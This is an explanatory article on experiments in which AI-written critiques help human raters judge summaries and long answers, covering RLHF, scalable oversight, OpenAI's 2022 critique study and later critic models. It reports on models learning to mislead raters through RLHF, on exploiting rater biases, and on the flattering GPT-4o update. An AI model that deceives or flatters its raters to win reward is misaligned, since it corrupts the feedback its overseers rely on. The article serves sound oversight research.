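# Human experiments on AI-written critiques for raters of summaries and long answers

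## What do these experiments test, and how is success measured?

Companies that build language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. Raters read a summary of an article or a long answer to a question, then score it, choose the better of two versions, or mark it as accurate or inaccurate. They miss flaws, often many. Since 2022, researchers have run controlled experiments on one possible remedy, in which a second model, the critic, writes critiques of the text for raters to see while judging. A critique is a short statement in ordinary language that names one flaw. The researchers compare raters who see critiques (assisted raters) with raters who work alone (unassisted raters), and measure how many more flaws the assisted raters report and whether those flaws are real.

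### How ratings enter training and testing

Ratings matter because developers train models on them. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good responses. The model then writes several responses to the same request, raters rank or compare them, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response raters will prefer. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Commercial developers repeat this process with new ratings each time.

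Developers also use ratings to test models. Summaries, long answers and essays are open-ended text with no single correct wording, so a program cannot mark them against an answer key. To find out whether a new model writes better summaries than the old one, developers therefore ask people, usually for one overall score. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) described this as the de facto standard method. Language models now do part of this rating, but developers still use human input to train the AI raters and human judgements to check them, as the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out.

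The reward model learns only which responses raters preferred. Suppose a language model writes two summaries of a news story, a plain one that is accurate and a smoother one that gives the wrong year for a court ruling. The rater prefers the smoother one because checking the year would mean going back to the article. One such mistake does little harm, and random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes in the same direction add up. If raters regularly leave dates unchecked, the reward model learns to favor smooth writing and not to penalize wrong dates, and training pushes the language model the same way. The raters who later test the finished model have the same habit, so they may well miss the errors too.

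*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this more exact by distinguishing what developers want, such as a correct answer, from what individual raters approve under time pressure and from what the reward model predicts raters will approve. Training raises the predicted approval, and it raises correctness only to the extent that the two agree. The paper's own experiments, in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people, are in serious doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code cut the source stories so short that the model could rarely have worked out the right answer. In the one setting the reviewers fixed, training raised accuracy. They did not rerun the experiments with human judges, and they accept the general argument that training on human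 approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

The effect has appeared at full scale in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and some testers thought the model slightly "off", but the company launched the update because users had rated it well. These users were not paid raters following instructions, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often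 paid raters go wrong.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another group give the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and departures from the source material lowered it far less. In a further experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and checked the crowdworkers' error marks against their own careful reading of a subset. The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger when the text was assertive. Assertive texts also tended to receive higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). The models date from 2023, and the researchers, who did the "expert" reading themselves, concede that it is not strictly unbiased. Still, this is the kind of consistent error that a model can learn to exploit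 in training.

### Models that help people judge models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the underlying difficulty "scalable oversight". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's developers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can inspect that closely for every training example, so they rely on signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, and miss a mess under the rug. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using models to make the inspection easier. In its scheme, recursive reward modeling, people train a model on a task they can judge, then use that model to help them judge a harder one, and so on. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for instance, the user would have assistants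 that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. The paper notes that if the assistants leave some aspect of the novel unexamined, training may push that aspect in any direction. Whether small mistakes grow from one round to the next was an open question. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) later used the term in a more demanding sense, for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean oversight of very many outputs.

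A critique is one of the simplest aids of this sort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a critic points out a few lines as faulty, a person can quickly judge whether they are. The model takes over the search, which is the hard part, and leaves the person with an easier judgment, as long as the person can check the critique itself.

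*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports the first large experiment with such critiques, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran at OpenAI. In one example, the task was to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does everything himself. The story's closing words reveal that he is Steve, from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, with the king as main character. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Every sentence of the summary could look fine to someone who had only skimmed the story. The flaw is an omission, which a rater can see only by going back to the source or by having someone point it out.

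### The basic experiment

Researchers collect a set of texts and have some raters judge each text with the model's help and others judge it without, since anyone who has already searched a text for flaws will search it better the second time. Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions, the pay, the pool of raters, and the timing. Jain and colleagues already had unassisted ratings when they first tested their assistant, but they collected a new set alongside the assisted ones because raters' performance may vary with the time of day or week and their skill may change with practice.

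The experiments ask raters for different things. Some ask them to list every flaw they can find, some ask only for a verdict, and some ask for both. A verdict is an overall judgement of the text (a score, a choice between two texts, or "accurate" or "inaccurate"). In several experiments, raters saw something similar to a critique instead of a critique itself, such as highlighted errors, candidate answers with reasons, or a fact-checking report. To produce its report, Jain and colleagues' system split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and proposed a rating. Results for one kind of help may not apply to another.

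### Counting flaws, and counting real ones

The easiest thing to count is the number of flaws that raters report. That count includes their mistakes, so it needs two companions. Recall is the share of the real flaws in a text that the rater reports. Precision is the share of the rater's reports that are real:

- recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws in the text
- precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported

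In an invented example, ten summaries have 20 real flaws between them. Unassisted raters report 10 flaws, of which 8 are real, while assisted raters report 18, of which 12 are real. Assistance raises the share of real flaws found from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of reported flaws that are real from 80% to 67%.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 10 | 18 | +80% |
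| Real flaws found | 8 | 12 | +50% |
| False reports | 2 | 6 | three times as many |
| Recall (out of 20) | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Precision | 80% | 67% | −13 points |

The real gain is 50%, not the 80% a reader would calculate from the first row alone, because four of the eight additional reports are false. Whether the extra true reports are worth the false ones depends on how the reports are used. An editor who checks each report before acting on it loses a little time to the four false ones, but if the reports go straight into training, the model loses reward for four mistakes it did not make.

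Whether critiques appear to slow raters down also depends on how time is measured. Suppose the unassisted raters spent 100 minutes on the ten summaries and the assisted raters spent 150. The assisted raters took 50% longer per summary, but both groups took 12.5 minutes per real flaw found. If the experimenters set a fixed time limit, time is no longer a useful outcome and instead becomes part of the task's difficulty.

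Verdict accuracy is the share of texts on which the rater's overall judgement agrees with the ground truth, the answer that the experimenters treat as correct. If a summary has two errors, a rater who finds one will already call it inaccurate, so finding the other doesn't change the verdict. A false report of an error in a flawless summary can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Recall can therefore rise while verdicts stay the same or get worse. When the verdict is a score out of seven, there is often no ground truth to compare it with. If assisted raters give lower scores, the experimenters can tell that the help influenced them, but not whether the new scores are closer to what the text deserves.

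Measuring recall, precision and accuracy requires knowing which flaws are real, and ordinary human labels are an unreliable guide to that. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) took 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, an existing collection in which people had marked factual errors, and used a language model to propose errors that the first annotators had missed. People then reviewed the proposals. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries that the collection had listed as consistent with their sources turned out to contain errors. Under the old list, correctly reporting any of the 504 added errors would have counted as a mistake and lowered a rater's precision. The longer list may also have gaps, and in some cases the reviewers could not decide whether a proposed error was real.

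Experimenters can get round this by planting flaws in the texts, so that they know at least some of the flaws there. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one of two long answers and asked three annotators which answer they preferred. Excluding ties, the annotators agreed with the ground truth 76.83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But 18% of their judgements were ties, and if every tie counts as a miss, the figure drops to about 63%. Jain and colleagues scored a similar option, "can't confidently assess", as incorrect. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted.

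### Relying on the help too much or too little

AI critics make mistakes, so their benefit depends on how raters treat their critiques. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice from an AI, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A rater over-relies by copying a false critique into the report and under-relies by dismissing a valid one. In the invented example, the four additional false reports show over-reliance if they came from the critic.

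Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance by taking the cases their assistant got wrong and comparing how assisted and unassisted raters did on them. They need the comparison because a rater may get such a case wrong simply because the text is hard. They measure under-reliance by counting how often assisted raters got a case wrong when the assistant had got it right. They note that the method has a weakness, because an assistant can reach a wrong conclusion and still show the rater useful evidence.

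Overall accuracy alone is not enough to measure success, though *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies only check whether people with AI do better than people alone. In Jain and colleagues' first round, unassisted raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly and the AI rater 87.7%. A person who copied all the AI's answers would have scored more than twelve points higher than the unassisted raters while contributing nothing and repeating all the AI's errors. The stricter standard is complementarity, in which people and a model together judge better than either does alone, which for those sentences means beating 87.7%.

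## How did the first large experiment on summaries work, and what did it find?

In an experiment published in June 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked raters to list the flaws in summaries, with or without a critic's suggestions, and compared the lists. Each summary answered a question about a single topic in a longer passage, such as what a story says about a man's disappearance or what an article says about the duties of a government office. OpenAI's contractors wrote between one and eight questions per passage and tried to avoid any that a reader could answer by searching for a keyword. They usually included one question on a topic the passage did not cover, for which the correct summary was "No answer". The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, most of them news.

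The researchers had first asked raters to choose between summaries, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. They then asked raters to list flaws instead, because they expected the effect of help to be easiest to measure on that task. The experiment is therefore a favourable test of critiques, and its gains may not carry over to other kinds of rating.

### Training the critic

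OpenAI trained the critic to imitate critiques written by contractors, who were paid by the hour and were all fluent in English, most as native speakers. In the first round, the contractors wrote questions and summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned a large language model on them. In the second round, the contractors scored summaries written by this model and then listed each summary's flaws, roughly from most to least serious, with one flaw per critique. Their instructions ruled out broad remarks such as "This answer could be better". In the third round, the model wrote between 8 and 16 critiques of each summary, and the contractors marked each critique as helpful or unhelpful. For summaries of this kind, the final training set contained 15,277 critiques and 41,724 judgements of helpfulness.

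The researchers trained one model on all of this material, so the critic was the same model that wrote the model-written summaries. They wanted the two roles to have equal abilities, so that the critic could also find any mistake the model could recognise while writing. They point out that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, so the model can catch errors in its own summaries when it reviews them, though it may miss some as a critic for the same reasons it made them as a writer.

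The researchers made the model write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one, so a rater could not take the existence of a critique as a sign that something was wrong. To help raters sort good critiques from bad, the model also gave each critique a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, which was its estimate of the probability that a person would mark the critique as helpful.

One of the paper's random samples shows both the critic's weakness and the score's usefulness. A summary of an article about Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, had "principals" where it should have had "principles". The critic produced five different critiques, all about that word. Three gave the right correction and scored from 0.58 to 0.73. The other two proposed adding a letter to "principals" and scored 0.13 and 0.15. None addressed what the summary said about Pompeo's views.

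The raters came from the same pool of contractors whose critiques the model had learned to imitate. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they were in effect using the model to make their raters more careful. They also doubt that a model trained only by imitation would raise an objection that no contractor would have written. Its critiques could remind a rater to check something or save a search through the passage, but they probably added little knowledge that the raters as a group lacked.

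### Three kinds of summary, with and without help

For the experiment, the researchers chose longer passages than those in the training set because they expected help to make more difference there. The training passages had fewer than 2,048 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text. That is under about 1,500 English words, by OpenAI's rough estimate of 75 words per 100 tokens. The passages in the experiment had between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers noticed no drop in the quality of the critic's writing on the longer texts.

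Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and then a misleading one. For the misleading summary, the contractor was told to include a clear flaw that readers would take a long time to recognise, such as a contradiction of an obscure detail in the passage or an omission that is easy to overlook. The contractor also wrote down the intended flaw, which later let the researchers check raters' reports against a known error.

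Every summary went to one rater who saw critiques and one who did not, so each question had six conditions and six raters. None of the six had read the passage before. The comparison for any single summary reflects the two raters' habits as well as the effect of the critiques, so the evidence comes from averages over many questions.

Both groups were told to list as many different flaws as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. These instructions probably make unassisted raters more thorough than they would be in ordinary rating work, where they are usually asked for an overall score or a choice.

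Raters labeled each flaw minor, medium, major or critical. OpenAI intended each level to be about twice as severe as the one before. Raters also put each flaw in a category: "coverage" if the summary left out relevant information, "accuracy" if it gave wrong information, "coherence" if it was confusing or badly written, and "other" for anything else. Finally, they scored the whole summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

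Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques. To make these vary, the critic wrote them at different settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. The software removed duplicates, sorted the critiques by helpfulness score and displayed the scores beside them. Raters could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it if they wished. They could also ignore the suggestions and write their own.

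### One question and its six raters

One passage was about Andrew Birkin, an English screenwriter and film director, and the question was what the text says about his character. The misleading summary is four sentences long. It describes Birkin as naughty as a boy and reckless as an adult, says that many people esteem his creativity, and suggests that he may be generous because he is a trustee of a children's arts charity. The contractor changed only one thing from the honest version, adding that Birkin was reckless "before he moved into a silver bus". Birkin never moves into a silver bus in the passage, but a rater working alone has to notice the phrase, question it, and search at least 1,500 words to find that out.

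The assisted rater had a critique with a helpfulness score of 0.87 that read, "The text doesn't say anything about Birkin moving into a silver bus," so they knew which word to look for. They adopted the critique and marked it as a major flaw. They also adopted one with a score of only 0.10, which called the last sentence irrelevant. That is debatable, since the sentence is about generosity and the question is about character. The rater then added a third flaw and gave the summary 3 out of 7.

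The rater who judged the same summary without help gave it a 5 and listed one flaw, that it "misconstrues certain details of the text". This rater may well have noticed the error about the bus, but the comment is too vague to show that or to help anyone correct the summary.

| Summary | Unassisted rater | Assisted rater |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, by a person | 7/7, no flaws | 5/7, one flaw: the remark about creativity is not about character |
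| Misleading, by a person | 5/7, one flaw: unspecified details are wrong | 3/7, three flaws: the silver bus, an irrelevant last sentence, and a claim about creativity that is not in the text |
| By the model | 5/7, one flaw: the earlier part is off the topic | 4/7, two flaws: the sentence about Birkin's sister is irrelevant, and the summary includes needless information |

The assisted raters listed six flaws in total and the unassisted raters two, but the difference of four overstates how much the critiques helped, because some of the flaws overlap. The model's summary opens with Birkin's parents, sister and schools, and every complaint about it was essentially that much of it has nothing to do with his character. The unassisted rater made this point once, while the assisted rater adopted two overlapping critiques, which were counted as two flaws.

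The appendix prints ten questions in this way. The researchers picked them at random, but only from questions for which every assisted rater had adopted at least one critique, so raters used the critiques more in these examples than was typical. Even so, they adopted only 38 critiques for 30 summaries, little more than one of a possible eight per summary. The adopted critiques had helpfulness scores ranging from 0.04 to 0.87, so raters did not just adopt those the model had ranked highly.

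The full results are public, including the critiques that raters saw, those they adopted or wrote, their scores, and the intended flaws in the misleading summaries. Saunders and colleagues also released the data they used to train the model. Anyone can count overlapping critiques across the whole experiment or re-evaluate the adopted ones, which is rare in this field.

### More flaws, especially minor ones

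Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters, without spending noticeably more time on each. They listed more flaws in all three kinds of summary. For the model-written summaries, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) also reports a 50% increase.

Most of the flaws that assisted raters listed came from the critic. For every 100 flaws that unassisted raters listed, assisted raters listed about 150. About 100 of those came from the critic, and the assisted raters wrote only about 50 themselves.

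This may be because the critic named many flaws that the raters would have found anyway, so they only had to click where they would otherwise have typed. Or raters may have searched less when they had a list of suggestions. The published averages fit both explanations. The difference matters for the kinds of flaws the critic tends to miss, because raters who search less will miss more of them than they would have alone.

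Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, and the rest went into their reports unchanged. Some edits were substantial. For example, one critique was that a summary failed to mention that a woman in a lift knew an old man as William and that he was a con artist. The rater kept the first half and replaced the second with another omission: that she seemed to have broken off contact with him eight years earlier.

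The increase extended to all severity levels and categories, but it was largest for minor flaws and missing content, and smaller for serious flaws and inaccuracies. This is partly because a summary of a few sentences has to leave out most of a 2,000-word passage, so a critic can almost always find another detail to ask for. In one sample, the question was about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, and the model's summary listed them. The unassisted rater found nothing wrong and gave the summary 7. The assisted rater gave it 5, after adopting a critique with a helpfulness score of 0.17 which objected that the summary did not identify the Treasury as the government's finance department.

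Other additions are easier to defend. In a story about a man who finds his co-worker Mike dead beside a cart, the honest human summary had the narrator looking for Mike at "the court". The unassisted rater judged the summary perfect, but the critic pointed out that the two men work at a golf course. The contractor who wrote the summary had not meant to mislead anyone, so this was an ordinary mistake of the kind raters regularly miss.

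A plain count gives critical and minor flaws equal weight. On OpenAI's severity scale, a critical flaw is worth about eight minor ones, so a 50% increase in the number of flaws may be much smaller when weighted by severity. The raters also set the severity levels themselves.

### Lower scores

Critiques also lowered the overall scores. Unassisted raters gave the model's summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 and found at least one flaw in 54% of them. Assisted raters gave an average of 4.9 and found at least one flaw in 78%.

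These two results are nearly the same. When OpenAI collected its training data, it required a critique with any score below 7, so a summary without a critique was one the rater considered perfect. In the ten printed samples, too, every rater who listed no flaws gave a 7. If that held throughout the experiment, the summaries in which raters found a flaw averaged about 4.4 without help and 4.3 with it. In that case, almost all of the fall in the average came from summaries that unassisted raters would have given a 7 but assisted raters marked down after reading a critique.

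The drop in full marks could be useful for training a reward model. Without critiques, raters gave full marks to 46% of the model's summaries, so their scores didn't distinguish between those summaries. With critiques the share fell to 22%, which gives a reward model more differences to learn from. Whether those differences are worth learning depends on whether the summaries lost marks over points like the golf courses or points like the finance departments.

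Individual raters also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. For the ten model summaries in the appendix, the assisted rater gave a lower score than the unassisted one in six cases, a higher score in three and the same score in one. One of the three summaries that the assisted rater scored higher was meant to say what an article about converts to Orthodox Judaism says about forbidden things. The model wrote "No answer", although the article names several. The unassisted rater called this a critical flaw and gave the summary 2 out of 7. The assisted rater adopted a critique naming one prohibition that the summary had left out, marked the omission as medium, and gave the summary 5. Perhaps the critique led the rater to treat a complete failure as a missing detail, or perhaps this rater was more lenient.

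Some scores look like mistakes. In a misleading summary of another story, soldiers came to take a girl's mother, but in the story itself they came for her father. The assisted rater adopted a critique that pointed this out and marked the error as critical, but still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

### Critics since 2022

The model that wrote the critiques in this experiment is now outdated. Even in 2022, in a separate test on summaries with known flaws, raters found its critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people. They preferred its critiques to those from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions in general.

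Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a successor called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They used the more powerful GPT-4 and added reinforcement learning, so the critic learned from people's rankings of its critiques as well as from examples. CriticGPT critiqued computer code, where a critic can often point to a definite fault. On code with errors that a model had made on its own, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

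In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists grade 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the journals' own reviewers and others by AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the evidence. On a combined measure, a critic built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI critics made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

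AI critics still make too much of small flaws. Kim and colleagues list excessive criticism of minor issues among the main causes of the AI critics' errors. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, found the same problem at AAAI, a large AI conference that supplied an AI review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. Authors and conference reviewers who answered a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

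McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors who had a critic's help wrote more comprehensive critiques of code than contractors working alone. None of these later studies repeats the comparison on summaries, so they do not show how much today's critics would help a rater of summaries. The gain may also depend on the type of flaw. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had removed information from the paper. Yet the much weaker critic of 2022 reported missing content more often than any other flaw, probably because it could compare the summary with the source passage, while a system reading a paper with a paragraph cut out has only the paper.

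## Were the additional flaws real?

A rater who sees eight critiques may accept some that are wrong, so assisted raters' longer lists do not prove that they found more real flaws. Saunders and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A false critique of a good summary can look exactly like a true critique of a bad one, and both add equally to the count of flaws.

The critic gave raters some bad critiques. The paper includes ten random samples of its work on model-written summaries, in which contractors marked 31 of the 70 critiques (44%) as unhelpful. At that rate, a list of eight would contain three or four that a rater should reject. Some are wrong about the source, and others are pointless. For example, one summary named "a cappella" as a way to perform Bach's motets, and the critic suggested adding that a cappella means without accompaniment.

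### How often people let false errors through

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly in an experiment on translations. The researchers gave professional translators news translations in which someone else, or a model, had already highlighted errors. The translators could delete or change these marks and add their own. In one document for each of two language pairs, the researchers also inserted false marks. They randomly picked one or two words where none of three earlier human raters had seen an error, and labeled them as a major error of a random type.

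The researchers expected the translators to keep almost none of these random marks, but translators kept an average of 12.8% unchanged in Chinese-English and 24.8% in English-German. A few translators raised these averages considerably. The median translator kept 8.8% and 13.5% respectively, while one English-German translator kept 78.8%. A random mark should be easier to reject than a false critique, which comes with a plausible reason. Translators who started from a model's marks still generally agreed better with double-checked human marks than those who started without any, so the false errors they accepted did not cancel out the benefit.

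People also report false flaws without help. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short texts drawn from longer descriptions. When experts checked a sample, they found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source. A fair test of critiques therefore has to compare the share of false reports with and without help.

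### The planted-flaw check

Saunders and colleagues could make that comparison for the misleading summaries because the contractor who wrote each one had also written down its intended flaw. They asked these contractors to read the other raters' reports and decide whether a rater had found the planted flaw and whether each critique was valid. The contractors knew what the planted flaw was, but had to judge for themselves whether the critiques were valid.

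One question was about the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. For the misleading summary, the contractor changed "the police service" to "the judges" in a sentence about preventing crime. The unassisted rater listed two sets of missing duties but missed this planted flaw. The assisted rater adopted a critique that identified it and reported nothing else.

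The table gives the results for all the misleading summaries. The figures after ± are one standard error, which is about how much a result would typically change if the researchers repeated the experiment with a new sample.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 | +18 points | 2.5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | +0.34 | 3.0 |
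| Valid critiques beyond the planted flaw, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.8 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% | −2 points | no standard error given |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the planted flaw, that is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, and the 18-point gap is about 2.5 times as large. If critiques made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. The gap in valid critiques is even less likely to be chance. The true probabilities are probably higher, because the standard errors don't account for the same contractors judging many summaries.

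The third difference is only 0.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time, so there is no good evidence that assisted raters found more valid flaws beyond the planted one. Taken at face value, 0.28 of the 0.34 additional valid critiques concerned the planted flaw. This reading assumes that the critiques in the third row, which the paper calls "novel", were about something else. That may not be quite right, because it would mean that the assisted group wrote 0.72 valid critiques per summary about the planted flaw, although they found it in only 45% of summaries. Either raters often made the same point twice, or the contractors used a stricter definition of "novel".

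The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which is good evidence against the worst explanation of the longer lists, that raters were simply accepting whatever the critic wrote. But a steady share of a longer list still means more false reports. Dividing the valid critiques by the valid share gives the total, if the share covers all critiques pooled together:

- unassisted: 0.62 ÷ 0.73 = 0.85 critiques per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid
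- assisted: 0.96 ÷ 0.71 = 1.35 critiques per summary, of which 0.39 were invalid

Assisted raters reported about 0.50 more critiques per summary, and about two thirds of the increase was valid. Valid critiques rose by 55% and invalid ones by about 70%, although the second figure is sensitive to rounding.

### Two thirds or 50%?

The paper's introduction gives the gain on planted flaws as 50%, but going from 27% to 45% is a gain of two thirds. OpenAI's summary gives the two percentages and uses "50%" only for the gain in the number of flaws found in model-written summaries. The discrepancy matters little, because the measurement is too imprecise to distinguish a gain of 50% from one of two thirds. Within one standard error, assisted raters could have found planted flaws from a third more often to twice as often as unassisted raters.

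Even with eight critiques on the screen and no time limit, raters missed the planted flaw in 55% of the misleading summaries. One of these summaries was about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The contractor had made it misleading by deleting the last sentence of the honest version, which said that the division handles almost 50 responsibilities in all. Neither the unassisted nor the assisted rater noticed that most of the duties were missing. The unassisted rater complained about an unnecessary remark on staff numbers. The assisted rater objected that the Treasury is not the same thing as its Customs and Excise Division, a point adopted from a critique with a helpfulness score of only 0.04.

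### The author as judge

In a forum post about OpenAI's results, a researcher who used to work with the team called the planted-flaw check the cleanest evaluation in the paper and noted that natural errors are much harder to measure. The check covers only the misleading summaries. Nobody had a record of the flaws in the model-written summaries, which are the kind that developers need people to rate. The 50% increase for those summaries has no equivalent check, and the share of valid flaws could well be lower, because the critic also had to critique summaries with little wrong in them, whereas every misleading summary has at least one definite flaw.

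The judges had also written the summaries, which is awkward when a rater finds a flaw that the writer did not intend. In the Azerbaijan example, both of the contractor's summaries gave "protecting ordinary citizens" as a duty of the Prosecutor's Office. The rater who judged the honest version without help pointed out that the article lists no such duty. If someone had made the same complaint about the misleading version, the contractor would have had to rule on their own mistake.

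OpenAI later saw a similar bias in its work on code. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to plant bugs, describe them, and then rate their own descriptions alongside critiques written by models. The contractors typically rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, so for the final evaluation the researchers made sure nobody rated their own critiques. In the summary experiment, writers' bias towards their own critiques would affect the share judged valid in both groups, so it should distort the comparison between the groups less than it distorts the percentages themselves. The writers probably could not favour one group on purpose either, because the critic model had learned to write like the contractors, and both used the odd phrase "misses to mention".

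A valid critique can also be trivial. Saunders and colleagues concede that some flaws raters found with help were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky", and the check does not weigh valid critiques by severity. Contractors could also be inconsistent about which critiques they counted as helpful. In one printed sample, a contractor marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as helpful and "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. The two critiques are the same in substance, though the contractor may have found the second redundant after the first or thought "should" was too strong.

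### How far raters agree about critiques

When two raters compared the same critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time on which was more helpful. Guessing would give 50%. As a rough guide, suppose that one critique in each pair really is better and that every rater picks it with the same probability, *p*, independently of the others. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

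*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.75

This gives *p* ≈ 0.85, so a single rater would choose the worse critique about one time in seven. But the 75% does not give an error rate for the valid share, because real raters disagree partly over taste, and preferring one critique to another is a different task from deciding whether a critique is valid.

The rate of agreement about critiques is still discouraging, because raters agreed about equally often when they compared summaries. If critiques are easier to judge than whole texts, one might expect raters to agree about them more often.

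Judgements of critiques are more consistent when the flaw is known. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better. They agreed much more when the code had a planted bug and they could read a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique had caught that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The rise from 27% to 45% is therefore more reliable than the 71% and 73%, which depend on one person's opinion of each critique.

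The code study also suggests that help from a critic can add false reports. Contractors working alone produced the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs, the critic alone produced the most, and contractors who started from the critic's comments fell between the two. These contractors often deleted the critic's comments, but evidently not all the bad ones. The researchers found that longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. They could not say which balance would be best for training, because they would have needed to collect separate training data for each one.

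### Suggested edits on news summaries

A later experiment used errors with known positions, so it did not depend on an author's judgement. *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that highlights words in a summary that the source does not support, suggests replacements, and links each sentence of the summary to evidence in the source. Unlike a critique, the tool shows the rater a correction and the relevant passage but leaves them to work out the objection.

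The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarise BBC news articles. In a separate evaluation, only about 1% of the words in its summaries were wrong, so the researchers had the same model add errors. They told it to change at most five or six words and to make the changes hard to detect, for instance by replacing a name with another from the same article. This gave them a record of which words were wrong.

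In a qualifying test, 23 people each checked one summary with the tool and one without. The researchers kept the four with the highest F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. These four then checked 96 summaries, half with the tool and half without, and had three minutes for each.

The raters found 62.2% of the erroneous words without help and 79.4% with it. Help therefore cut the share they missed by nearly half, from 37.8% to 20.6%. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.02). The gain of 17 percentage points is close to the 18 points for planted flaws in OpenAI's experiment, but the measures differ. Krishna and colleagues counted words, so a five-word error counted five times as much as a wrong digit.

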